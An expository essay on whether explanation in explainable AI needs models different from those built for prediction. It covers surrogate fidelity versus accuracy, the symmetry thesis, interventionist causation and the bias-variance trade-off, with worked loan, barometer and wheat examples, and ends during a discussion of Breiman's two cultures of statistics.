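# Whether explanation and understanding need different models from those built for predictive accuracy in explainable AI

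## Surrogate models, accuracy and fidelity

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine-learning research that tries to make trained models and their outputs intelligible to people. Researchers in the field often take a model that nobody can follow, fit a simpler one to its outputs, and present the simpler one as an explanation. They judge it mostly by how closely the two models agree. Computer scientists, statisticians and philosophers of science disagree about whether close agreement is enough. Some hold that explaining and predicting are different jobs, and that understanding requires a model built differently from one meant to predict.

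### Opaque models and the demand for explanations

A machine-learning model is a function that turns facts about a case into a prediction. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history and predict whether that applicant will repay a loan. A learning algorithm builds the function by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit past cases. A neural network can contain millions of these numbers. An engineer can print them all out, but she could not tell from them why the network predicted that a particular applicant would default.

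An opaque model, or black box, is one whose workings people cannot follow by inspection. Whether a model is opaque depends partly on its size and on who is inspecting it. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, notes that rule lists and decision trees, which have a reputation for being readable, can grow until they are harder to follow than a compact network. Secrecy also makes models opaque. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, give the example of COMPAS, a score for an offender's risk of reoffending, whose formula the company Northpointe treats as a trade secret.

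People want explanations of such models for different reasons. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) describes the legal requirement that a bank be able to give a customer a clear reason for turning down a loan, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the United States and similar rules in Europe. Engineers want to catch models that are right for bad reasons. Guidotti and colleagues mention a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Scientists who train a model on medical or biological data often want to learn about the disease.

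### How to make a surrogate

A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to the outputs of an opaque model in order to explain it. To build one, modellers run the opaque model on a set of inputs, either past cases or invented ones, and train a readable model to reproduce its outputs. The real outcomes play no part in the fitting. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, calls the opaque model the "teacher". The readable model is generally a decision tree (a branching series of questions), a rule list (if-then rules that apply in order) or a linear model (a weighted sum with few enough weights to read).

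In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik used TREPAN, an algorithm from 1995, to grow a decision tree by querying a neural network. At each step, TREPAN extends the branch that could most improve the tree's agreement with the network. It estimates this by multiplying the share of cases that reach the end of the branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm runs short of data in the lower branches, because each question splits the remaining cases. TREPAN can generate more cases and have the network label them, so Craven and Shavlik could require at least 1,000 cases before it chose any question. They also capped the tree at 15 questions to keep it readable.

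A TREPAN tree is a global surrogate because it stands in for the whole network. A local surrogate covers one case and its neighbourhood. To explain a single refused application, a method such as LIME makes many slightly altered copies of it, queries the opaque model on all of them, and fits a small linear model in which the closest copies count most. The altered copies may be unrealistic. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added random noise to five numerical columns of American census records and found that about 73 percent of the resulting records described physically impossible people, for example with a negative capital gain. Noise that preserved the correlations between the columns did no better. A local surrogate fitted to such copies partly describes how the opaque model treats applicants who could not exist.

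### Ten loan applicants

Predictive accuracy and fidelity are easy to confuse. Predictive accuracy is how well a model's outputs match real outcomes on cases outside its training data, while fidelity is how well a surrogate's outputs match those of the opaque model. Guidotti and colleagues observe that the same calculation can be used for both, with the opaque model's predictions replacing real outcomes when measuring fidelity.

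Suppose a bank has a network that predicts whether applicants will repay, and an analyst fits a surrogate of four rules to it:

1. If the applicant missed two or more payments in the past year, predict default.
2. Otherwise, if debts exceed 40 percent of yearly income, predict default.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has been in the current job for less than a year, predict default.
4. Otherwise, predict repayment.

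The analyst then tries both models on ten past applicants who were not in either model's training data. The bank lent to all ten, so it knows how each loan turned out.

| Applicant | Missed payments | Debt as share of income | Years in job | Network predicts | Surrogate predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15% | 6 | repay | repay (rule 4) | repaid |
| 2 | 3 | 20% | 4 | default | default (rule 1) | defaulted |
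| 3 | 0 | 55% | 9 | default | default (rule 2) | repaid |
| 4 | 1 | 30% | 3 | repay | repay (rule 4) | repaid |
| 5 | 0 | 10% | 0.5 | default | default (rule 3) | repaid |
| 6 | 0 | 25% | 12 | repay | repay (rule 4) | defaulted |
| 7 | 2 | 50% | 2 | default | default (rule 1) | defaulted |
| 8 | 1 | 35% | 5 | default | repay (rule 4) | defaulted |
| 9 | 0 | 45% | 1 | default | default (rule 2) | defaulted |
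| 10 | 0 | 5% | 8 | repay | repay (rule 4) | repaid |

The network is wrong about applicants 3, 5 and 6, so its accuracy is 70 percent. The surrogate agrees with the network on every applicant except number 8, so its fidelity is 90 percent. It repeats the network's three mistakes and is also wrong about applicant 8, so its accuracy is 60 percent.

A surrogate can also be more accurate than it is faithful. A different rule list that got all ten outcomes right would predict better than the network, but its fidelity would be only 70 percent, because it would disagree with the network on the three applicants the network misjudged. When there are only two possible outcomes, fidelity constrains accuracy. If the network's accuracy is *a* and the surrogate's fidelity is *f*, the surrogate's accuracy must lie between *a* − (1 − *f*) and *a* + (1 − *f*), since each disagreement either makes a correct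 prediction wrong or a wrong one correct. At 90 percent fidelity, the loan surrogate's accuracy had to be between 60 and 80 percent, and it was 60 percent.

Fidelity and accuracy also differ on real data. On a heart-disease dataset, Craven and Shavlik's tree agreed with its network 94.1 percent of the time but classified only 81.8 percent of patients correctly. On a dataset of promoters, the stretches of DNA that start the reading of a gene, accuracy was higher than fidelity, at 87.6 percent compared with 85.7 percent. In all four of their test domains, the tree was also more accurate than trees that other algorithms learned directly from the data, so copying a good network can be a decent way to get a good small model.

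As in the loan table, a surrogate can match its model closely and still describe the customers worse than a model the analyst could have fitted without it. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. He scored everything by R², on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The surrogate matched the network at 0.92. Against the real costs, the network scored 0.87, the surrogate 0.67, and a linear model fitted directly to the data 0.78. If the network had learned the true average cost for every kind of customer, the best linear surrogate for it would have been the same as the best linear model of the data. The surrogate therefore scored lower than the direct linear model either because it copied the network's errors or because of chance in the sample. This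 result comes from one network on one dataset.

A fidelity score also depends on the cases used to calculate it. Burger fitted local surrogates around each of 50 points in an artificial classification problem. Their average squared disagreement with the network was 0.054 across the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the point being explained, so the overall figure understated the disagreement where fidelity mattered most.

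Even so, output matching has become a standard test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists 34 works under that heading. In a recent example, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model and a human analyst each built surrogates for 32 clinical models using only queries. The language model's surrogate matched the original more closely in 28 of the 32 cases, and a typical run took 16 minutes. High-fidelity surrogates are now quick to produce, which makes it more important to know how much high fidelity matters.

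*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) found researchers using "fidelity" and "faithfulness" for the same broad idea, how well an explanation captures a model's behaviour. It helps to distinguish them. Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation reports what the opaque model computes or relies on, and matching outputs does not establish it. If the bank's network also received postcodes, and predicted default for heavily indebted applicants because of where they live, Rule 2 would still match its outputs but would be false as a report of what the network relies on. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which tested open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, likewise found that two models could agree in their predictions without agreeing on which parts of the input drove them.

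### The model and the world

When a surrogate is used to explain, the target of the explanation (the thing it is meant to explain) could be either the opaque model or the part of the world that the opaque model makes predictions about, in this case borrowers. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez contrasts surrogates with the models of ordinary science, where a very simple model and a full-scale one share a target in nature or society, while a surrogate's target is another model.

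If Applicant 5 asks why the network predicted that she would default, "less than a year in the job" may be a good answer. The same rule is a poor guide for the bank's economist, who wants to know what makes people default, because the only applicant it flagged repaid her loan.

The choice of target also determines how predictive success is measured. Fidelity measures how well a surrogate predicts the network's outputs, while accuracy measures how well the network predicts what borrowers do. Whether high fidelity is enough to explain a model is therefore a separate question from whether high accuracy is enough to explain the world, and the answers could differ.

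Explanation also differs from understanding. An explanation answers a why-question. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) traces this idea to Aristotle, who distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing why. Understanding something means grasping it well enough to reason about it, and a person can have an explanation without that grasp. Páez imagines someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the planet but has no idea how a huge volcanic eruption would affect the temperature. That person knows why the earth is warming but does not understand it. Applicant 5 is in a similar position if all she has is rule 3. With the whole list, she can work out that, according to the surrogate, waiting six months would help unless she ran her debts up to half her income in the meantime. Whether this lets her understand the network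 depends on how far the surrogate can be trusted, and philosophers disagree about how much falsehood understanding can tolerate.

### Three claims in one question

To ask whether explanation and understanding need different models from those built for predictive accuracy is to ask about three claims at once.

The mildest claim is that what makes a model good at explaining differs from what makes it good at predicting. A stronger claim is that the best model by one standard is often not the best by the other. The stronger claim doesn't follow from the mildest, because one model may be the best by both standards, just as the tallest person in a room may also be the heaviest.

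Even if the most accurate model is not the best one for explanation, a single model may still serve both purposes well enough. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease tree was less accurate than the network it copied, but by under three percentage points, and a doctor could read it. Guidotti and colleagues use the term "transparent box design" for training a readable model directly on the data, without an opaque model. This sometimes works. Páez describes a checklist that Jung and colleagues built in 2017 for deciding which defendants to release before trial. It used only the defendant's age and any earlier failure to appear in court, but performed about as well as random forests (large collections of decision trees) that used 64 facts. The checklist is a counterexample to the claim that no single model can ever serve both purposes well, at least if explanation requires only readability. If explanation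 means showing why people miss their court dates, the checklist doesn't obviously provide it.

Each claim calls for a different kind of argument. Analyses of what an explanation is can show that explanation and prediction have different standards, but not which models best meet them. Statistical results about when a wrong model predicts better than the true one bear on whether the best model for prediction is also the best for explanation. Testing the claim that no single model can do both requires trying to build one for each task, with a stated target.

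## Is explaining the same as predicting?

In 1948, the philosophers of science Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explaining an event and predicting it take the same reasoning. If they were right, explanation and prediction would not even have different standards. Most philosophers had rejected this view by the late 1960s, but the objections to one half of it are stronger than the objections to the other.

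### Explanation as deduction from laws

When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops for a moment and then climbs. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, explain why. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury, whose level falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass. This explanation combines particular facts (the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury, and it is in hot water) with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, the facts and laws entail that the mercury will first drop and then rise.

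Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an adequate explanation:

1. The statement of what happened must follow logically from the explanation.
2. The explanation must contain general laws, and the deduction must need them.
3. Experiment or observation must be able to test the explanation, at least in principle.
4. Everything in the explanation must be true.

They considered replacing the fourth condition with one requiring strong support from the available evidence. An account could then be a correct explanation for fifty years and stop being one when new evidence went against it, but they thought it more natural to say that it had never been correct.

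They argued that the same conditions apply to predictions. The philosopher Heather Douglas gives the example of a cannonball in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*. A gunner who knows Newton's laws and how the gun is fired can deduce the ball's path. This deduction explains the path if the ball has already landed and predicts it if the gun has yet to fire.

Philosophers later named this the symmetry thesis. It holds that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim stated only the first claim outright. The second claim follows if predictions and explanations must meet the same conditions and differ only in what people already know when they make the deduction.

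### Predictions that do not explain

A flagpole 10 metres tall casts a shadow 17.3 metres long when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. We can deduce the shadow's length from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this deduction explains why the shadow is that long.

The deduction also works in reverse. From the shadow, the angle and the same law, a surveyor can deduce that the pole is 10 metres tall. This is a prediction if she has not yet measured the pole because, as Douglas points out, whether something is a prediction depends on what the predictor knows, not on whether the event lies in the future. Her deduction meets all four conditions, but the pole's height is due to whoever built it, not to its shadow.

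A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm but doesn't explain it. Low air pressure moves the needle and also helps cause the storm. A defender of the symmetry thesis might answer that "storms follow low readings" is not a law, so a forecast based on it was never an adequate prediction in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense. That answer depends on an account of what a law is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel considered the familiar proposals and found them all inadequate. The defender's answer also doesn't work for the flagpole, because the surveyor relies on a real law of optics.

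Irrelevant facts can support perfect predictions too. In an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, John Jones regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so Jones will not become pregnant. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, so the prediction is certain to succeed, but the argument doesn't explain why Jones won't become pregnant, because the pills have nothing to do with it.

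These cases refute the claim that every adequate prediction explains. They also matter for machine learning, where a model can use any input that improves its predictions, whether that input causes the outcome, results from it or is a sign of something else.

### An explanation that could not have predicted

Paresis is a late form of syphilis that attacks the brain. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, and most of them never do. A doctor who knows only that a patient has untreated syphilis should therefore predict that he will not develop paresis. If he develops it anyway, the doctor can still explain it by pointing to his untreated syphilis. Michael Scriven, one of the symmetry thesis's main critics, used this example in 1959 to argue that an explanation of an event need not have been enough to predict it.

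Hempel and Oppenheim discuss a car that overturned "because" a tyre burst at high speed. They regard this explanation as incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. When nobody knows how to supply the missing part, they wrote, such an explanation at best points to a correlation and suggests where to do more research. On this view, the syphilis is part of an explanation of the patient's paresis, and the missing part is whatever distinguishes him from the three patients in four who did not develop it.

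Scriven didn't think ordinary explanations were incomplete in this way. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the debate, recounts Scriven's example of a car radiator that burst because the owner left the car outside without antifreeze on a night when the temperature fell to 10°F. If someone doubts this explanation, the owner can cite the law that water expands when it freezes. Hempel considered the law a part of the explanation that the owner had left out because it was obvious, while Scriven thought it justified an explanation that was already complete.

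Later theories relaxed the demand for certainty. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, added an inductive kind of explanation to the deductive kind, in which statistical laws make the event highly probable without guaranteeing it. Paresis fails this test as well, since a probability of one in four is not high. Salmon's 1971 model dropped the demand for high probability. In this model, an explanation lists the factors that change the probability of the outcome, and it is no worse if that probability is low. Untreated syphilis raises the probability of paresis from zero to one in four, so it belongs in the explanation. But the same facts then also explain why another patient with untreated syphilis did not develop paresis. Salmon accepted this, though he knew many people would find it odd.

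How much the paresis case proves depends on which question the doctor is asked. Untreated syphilis seems to fully explain why this man has paresis when his brother, who never had syphilis, does not. But the doctor can't explain why he has it when another patient with untreated syphilis does not, and finding out why would also improve her predictions.

Radioactive decay is a harder case for Hempel and Oppenheim, because physicists usually hold that no missing fact would let them predict when a particular atom will decay. Norwood Russell Hanson, another early critic, argued that quantum mechanics can explain single events that it does not allow anyone to predict. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that quantum mechanics explains only the probability of decay, which physicists can deduce in advance. If so, the symmetry would hold for what the theory explains.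 The claim that explanations must be able to predict is therefore easier to defend than the claim that predictions must explain.

### What would change if something else changed

The surveyor's deduction, the barometer and the pills all lack information about what would happen if things were different. Shortening the flagpole would shorten its shadow, but removing the shadow by flooding the ground with light would not change the pole's height. If Jones stopped taking the pills, he still wouldn't become pregnant. The patient with syphilis would not have developed paresis if a doctor had treated him, even though most untreated patients don't develop it either.

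The philosopher James Woodward built an account of explanation on this idea in 2003. On his interventionist account, an explanation shows how the outcome would have been different if someone or something had changed one of the factors it cites. An intervention is a change to one thing, X, that can affect another, Y, only through X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four requirements for an intervention. It must fully control X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. It must not itself result from something that affects Y by such a route. And it must leave Y's other causes unchanged.

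Ordinary experiments can break these rules. Suppose researchers give patients a useless drug and the patients recover because they expect to. Recovery correlates with taking the drug, and the researchers controlled who took it, but giving it affected recovery through the patients' expectations rather than the drug's chemistry. Similarly, someone who sets a barometer's needle by hand is not intervening in the required sense if she bases the setting on the air pressure. The needle would still correlate with the weather, because her choice does.

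The barometer shows the difference between observing and intervening in numbers. Imagine a town with these records for 1,000 days:

| Barometer | Days | Days with a storm | Probability of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 160 | 0.8 |
| Not low | 800 | 40 | 0.05 |
| All days | 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 |

Suppose the needle is low on exactly the days when the air pressure is low, and the needle has no effect on the weather. A resident who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 0.8.

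Now someone holds the needle down for 1,000 days of the same kind of weather. The air pressure is still low on 200 of those days, and 160 of them have storms. Storms also occur on 40 of the other 800 days. The reading is low on all 1,000 days and 200 of them have storms, so the probability of a storm given a low reading is now 0.2. This is the same as the base rate, because the reading no longer depends on the pressure.

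The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this. P(storm | low), the probability of a storm given that someone observes a low reading, is 0.8. P(storm | do(low)) is the probability of a storm given that someone sets the reading to low. It equals the sum of the storm probabilities at each level of air pressure, weighted by how common each level is: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.2.

With the same numbers, a forecaster who predicts a storm whenever the needle is low and no storm otherwise is right on 160 stormy days and 760 calm ones, an accuracy of 92 percent. If someone held the needle down, she would predict a storm every day and be right 20 percent of the time. If someone set the needle each morning by tossing a coin, she would be right half the time. A second forecaster who uses the air pressure itself also scores 92 percent on the original records, and he would still score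 92 percent whatever anyone did to the needle. On undisturbed days the two forecasters always make the same prediction, so no number of records from such days could show which of them had the better explanation.

Two models can also agree on the data when they measure all the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a pair of equation systems that have this property. To put one such pair into a bank's terms, let X be a borrower's income, Y her savings and Z the amount she repays, with U and V standing for everything the bank has not measured. The numbers are again invented. In the first model, savings depend on income, and repayment depends on both:

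Y = 2X + U

Z = X + 3Y + V

Replacing Y in the second equation with 2X + U gives Z = 7X + 3U + V. The second model therefore keeps the equation for savings but makes repayment depend on income alone, with W standing for 3U + V:

Y = 2X + U

Z = 7X + W

The two models imply the same correlations between income, savings and repayment. In the second, people who save more than others on the same income still repay more, but only because something unmeasured, such as thrift, affects both. Suppose the bank adds one unit to every borrower's savings without changing anyone's income. According to the first model, each borrower will repay three units more. According to the second, repayments will stay the same. A bank considering such a scheme needs to know which model is right, but it can't tell from its records of income, savings and repayment.

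The intervention that matters depends on what is being explained. To learn what a bank's network relies on, an analyst can change "half a year in the job" to "two years" in an applicant's file and run the network again. This intervention on the network's input may show that job length affects the prediction, but not whether two years in the job would make the applicant more likely to repay. To learn that, someone would have to find out what happens to repayment when people actually stay in their jobs longer.

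Woodward's account defines causes by means of interventions, but the definition of an intervention already mentions causes, so the account can't reduce causation to anything simpler. According to the encyclopedia, this circularity is harmless because a researcher can check that she has intervened properly on X without already knowing whether X causes Y. It is also unclear whether all explanations are causal. Douglas borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton about air force pilots who seemed to fly worse after praise and better after criticism. A more ordinary flight tends to follow an unusually good or bad one, whatever the instructor says. This explains the pattern statistically, without naming a cause.

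### Prediction over a wider range of cases

A defender of prediction can accept the barometer example and still argue that explaining is a demanding kind of predicting. "If someone forces the needle down, the probability of a storm will be 0.2" is itself a prediction, and it is easy to test. The first forecaster's rule gives the wrong probability. On this view, her rule is flawed because it predicts badly once the range of cases includes interventions. An explanation would then be a model that predicts well over that wider range.

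This is a strong reply, because interventionists describe explanations in terms of what would happen under various changes. It is weaker when nobody can make the change. The moon's gravity explains the tides, though no one can move the moon to check. A defender can answer that people can still use Newton's laws to work out what would happen, and can test those laws elsewhere. But then the predictions that would make the model explanatory include many that nobody will ever compare with an outcome.

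Salmon tested the reply with an extreme case, Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that can predict everything. In 1978 he argued that we would still want explanations even with the demon's powers, because explanations reveal the mechanisms that produce events. By 1989 he had come to think that the demon would have no reason to ask why. Douglas sensibly points out that people lack the demon's powers. We need explanations because the world is too complicated for us to predict without them.

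She accepts that the symmetry thesis failed but thinks philosophers overreacted by treating prediction as irrelevant to explanation. As evidence, she cites a paragraph in the 1948 paper where Hempel and Oppenheim wrote that explanation matters because of its "potential predictive force", which lets people anticipate events and partly control them. Hempel cut that paragraph when he reprinted the paper in 1965.

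Douglas proposes that explanations are useful in science because they help people come up with new predictions, which then test the explanations. The symmetry thesis required an explanation to predict the event it explained, whereas Douglas requires only that it lead to further predictions. The paresis explanation meets this requirement easily. It could not have predicted that this patient would fall ill, but it does lead to the prediction that treating syphilis early will prevent paresis. Someone who thinks low pressure causes rain will look for rain wherever the pressure is low, will often be wrong, and will learn that temperature and moisture matter too. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots fails the requirement because it yields either no clear predictions or ones that soon turn out false.

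Her proposal also guards against explanations that merely feel right. Douglas cites J. D. Trout, who argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding can come from overconfidence and hindsight. Once people know how something turned out, they easily settle on a story they would never have come up with beforehand. They can find out that the story is wrong by making new predictions. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009), a reply to the modeller Joshua Epstein, similarly objects to giving prediction only a minor part in judging explanations.

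Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, disagrees about why explanations are valuable. He grants that they help with prediction and control but considers finding them a goal of science in its own right. This makes little difference to how scientists should check an explanation, because he also wants independent evidence that rules out the alternatives. He denies that an explanation's appeal, or a virtue such as simplicity, is a sign that it is true.

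Douglas's test alone does not distinguish an explanation from a mere predictor. The barometer rule makes a new, testable prediction every morning, and 92 percent of these predictions come true. The pressure explanation also makes predictions about new kinds of situation, such as a town where someone has tampered with the barometers. A model can produce any number of forecasts without helping anyone think of testing a case like that.

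Machine-learning researchers do test their models on new cases. Lipton argued that a successful prediction supports a theory more than a fit to known facts does, because the theorist can't have fudged the theory to get it. Douglas and Magnus report in *State of the field* that philosophers still disagree about how much such successes are worth. Setting aside test data prevents much the same kind of fudging, but test data usually come from the same source as the training data. If the training records come from days when nobody touched the barometer, the test records generally do too, and the first forecaster will score about 92 percent again.

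More records of the same kind would not help her either. Her problem therefore differs from the statistical one, where a wrong model can sometimes predict better than the true one because data are scarce. A forecaster can be as accurate under intervention as on observed cases, as the one who uses the air pressure is when someone moves the needle. But the 92 percent doesn't show this, since both forecasters have it. To find out, someone has to move the needle or already know what moves it.

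## Why the best predictor need not be the true model

The two barometer forecasters were equally accurate, though only one used a cause of storms. When data are scarce, a false model can even predict better than the true one. The statistician Galit Shmueli (2010) used this result in *To Explain or to Predict?* to argue that people should build models differently for explanation than for prediction.

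### Testing theories and forecasting cases

Shmueli defines explaining as causal explanation, and explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test causal theories. These theories usually link constructs, abstractions such as trust or poverty that nobody can measure directly. Researchers measure stand-ins for them, fit a model to the measurements and draw conclusions about the theory. In the social sciences, the model is nearly always a regression on observational data, which by itself shows only associations, so the causal claim comes from the theory. She defines predictive modelling as applying a statistical model or algorithm to data in order to predict new or future observations.

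She lists four differences between the two activities:

1. Explanatory modellers want a function that represents how causes produce an effect. Predictive modellers need only an association.
2. Explanatory modellers build the function from a theory, and may keep a variable the theory calls for even if its estimated effect is not statistically significant. Predictive modellers often let the data determine the function, and they need not be able to interpret it.
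3. Explanatory modellers look back, testing hypotheses they already hold. Predictive modellers look forward, so they can use only what they will know when they make the prediction. Today's oil price may help explain today's airfares, but next month's oil price can't help anyone forecast next month's airfares, because nobody knows it yet.
4. Explanatory modellers try to minimise bias. Predictive modellers try to minimise the combination of bias and estimation variance.

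Explanation and prediction call for different variables. Lucking-Reiley and colleagues studied 461 eBay coin auctions to find out what affects the final price. They left out the number of bids because it depends on the bidders' own choices. A forecast made halfway through an auction should include the bids so far, because they help to predict the price. Shmueli also describes Netflix's million-dollar contest to better predict its customers' film ratings. An explanation of why people like certain films would need to cover what the films are like. Yet one of the winning teams found that knowing a film's actors and director did not improve its best models, while knowing which films a customer had chosen to rate did.

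Some of this separation follows from Shmueli's definitions. The contrast between looking back and looking forward is also less sharp than she makes it, since Douglas wants scientists to test explanations by making new predictions, and Shmueli herself expects an explanatory model to predict with some accuracy. Her argument about bias and variance is stronger, because it shows that the model that predicts best can be one the modeller knows is false.

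### Noise, bias and variance

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy has bias. One whose readings jump around the correct weight has variance. Predictions can go wrong in both ways. Suppose a researcher fits a model to a sample of cases and uses it to predict the outcome *Y* of a new case. If she could repeat this with many different samples, her average squared error would be:

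expected prediction error = noise variance + bias² + estimation variance

The noise variance is the error that would remain even if she knew the true model exactly. Bias is the difference between her average prediction across all the samples she might have drawn and the true average outcome for cases like this one. Estimation variance is how much her prediction changes from sample to sample. She can't reduce the noise by choosing a different model, but she can often reduce bias by accepting more estimation variance, or reduce estimation variance by accepting more bias.

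Explanatory modellers mainly try to reduce bias because the coefficients are what they want to estimate. If a coefficient is biased, collecting more data only makes them more confident in the wrong value. Variance concerns them less because it shrinks as the sample grows and they can report it as a margin of error. Predictive modellers only care about the total error from bias and variance, so they accept a little bias if it lowers variance enough to reduce that total. Some of their standard methods do this deliberately, such as ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients towards zero.

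### When leaving out a true cause helps

The simplest way to accept more bias in exchange for less variance is to leave predictors out of a model. In an appendix, Shmueli compares a true linear model with a version that omits some of its predictors, and cites a general result from Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007).

Suppose the true model is a linear regression with *p* coefficients and noise variance σ². A modeller fits it to *n* cases, then predicts a new outcome for each of those same cases. Each estimated coefficient adds σ² to the total estimation variance over the *n* cases, so the true model has a total variance of *p*σ² and no bias. If she leaves out *q* predictors, the variance falls to (*p* − *q*)σ².

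In return, she gets some bias. The omitted predictors contributed something to each outcome, and the remaining predictors can stand in for part of it if they are correlated with the omitted ones. The bias is the part they can't replace. Squared and added up over all the cases, it equals β₂ᵀX₂ᵀ(I − H₁)X₂β₂. Here X₂β₂ is what the omitted predictors contribute to each outcome, and multiplying by (I − H₁) removes whatever the remaining predictors can reproduce. The smaller model therefore predicts better when

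*q*σ² > β₂ᵀX₂ᵀ(I − H₁)X₂β₂

In words, the noise variance times the number of omitted predictors must be greater than the signal that only those predictors carry.

Suppose a wheat field's yield depends on the nitrogen and phosphorus in its soil. Each extra unit of either nutrient adds 0.3 bushels per acre, and everything else that affects the yield amounts to noise with a variance of 4. All quantities are differences from their averages, and each nutrient has a variance of 1. Spreading manure adds both nutrients at once, so the two are correlated at 0.9.

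Suppose a modeller is considering leaving out phosphorus, so *q* = 1 and she would save 4. Nitrogen accounts for 0.9² = 81 percent of the variation in phosphorus, leaving 19 percent that it can't account for. With 50 fields, she would lose a signal of 50 × 0.3² × 0.19 = 0.86, which is less than 4, so the false model, without phosphorus, predicts better. The lost signal grows with the number of fields, reaching 17.1 with 1,000, and the true model predicts better from 234 fields upward.

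Dividing these totals by the number of fields gives the average squared error per field:

| Model | Fields | Noise | Bias² | Estimation variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both nutrients (true) | 50 | 4 | 0 | 0.160 | 4.160 |
| Nitrogen only (false) | 50 | 4 | 0.017 | 0.080 | 4.097 |
| Both nutrients (true) | 1,000 | 4 | 0 | 0.008 | 4.008 |
| Nitrogen only (false) | 1,000 | 4 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 4.021 |

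With 50 fields, the false model's error is only 1.5 percent lower, but a farmer who used it as an explanation would make a large mistake. Because the model omits phosphorus, nitrogen's coefficient includes part of phosphorus's effect and averages 0.57. The farmer would expect 0.57 extra bushels from adding a unit of nitrogen alone but get 0.3, and he would also think that phosphorus had no effect.

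The true model would not help him much either. With 50 fields, the standard error of its phosphorus coefficient is 0.65, more than twice the true effect, and the estimate would be negative in about one sample in three. The true model's advantage is that he could see from the large standard error that the estimate is unreliable. When *q* = 1, the inequality compares a predictor's true effect with the standard error of its estimate, and leaving the predictor out improves prediction if the effect is smaller.

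Shmueli lists the conditions under which the smaller model predicts better: noisy data, weak effects, highly correlated predictors, and either a small sample or omitted variables that hardly vary. She attributes the difference between explaining and predicting to the gap between constructs and their measurements. But in this example, scarce data are enough to make the false model predict better, even though the modeller measures both nutrients perfectly and knows the form of the true model.

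### What more data can fix

As the sample grows, the estimation variance shrinks towards zero, but the false model's bias does not change. Shmueli quotes the statisticians Konishi and Kitagawa, who wrote in 2007 that finding the true structure and predicting well may not differ significantly when data are unlimited or free of noise. Her inequality is therefore a weaker argument against using a predictive model as an explanation when the modeller has a million cases and a few dozen variables.

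Very large models can depart from the usual trade-off between bias and variance. Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, describes a pattern called double descent. As modellers add parameters, the prediction error first falls and then rises, as the trade-off implies. Once the model has more parameters than there are training cases, the error can fall again, because the variance drops without the bias going up. Neural networks often work in this range. Del Giudice thinks such models can represent a phenomenon accurately, but in a form so convoluted that people learn little from it.

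That may be too generous to them. A prediction has low bias when it matches the average outcome for cases with given inputs, and the predictions of the forecaster who relied on the barometer did that too. *Everything Is Prediction* points out that predictive accuracy alone can't establish what an intervention would do.

### Many models with about the same accuracy

Models can also remain nearly tied in accuracy however much data there is. With data from unlimited fields, the nitrogen-only model and a phosphorus-only model would each have an error of 4.017, compared with 4 for the true model. A farmer would conclude from the first that only nitrogen matters and from the second that only phosphorus does. With enough fields, a statistician could establish that the model with both nutrients is better, but a 0.4 percent difference in error matters little to someone who wants accurate forecasts.

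This is model multiplicity, in which many models predict about equally well but work differently. Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same incident. Researchers now use the term Rashomon set for all the models whose error is within some tolerance of the best (*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, 2026). With a tolerance of 1 percent, all three wheat models belong to the set.

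Breiman, criticising his own profession, divided statisticians into two cultures. Members of the data modelling culture, by his estimate 98 percent of statisticians, assume that a particular process generated the data, such as a linear equation with random noise. They estimate the equation's coefficients and interpret them as facts about nature. Members of the algorithmic modelling culture treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on new cases.

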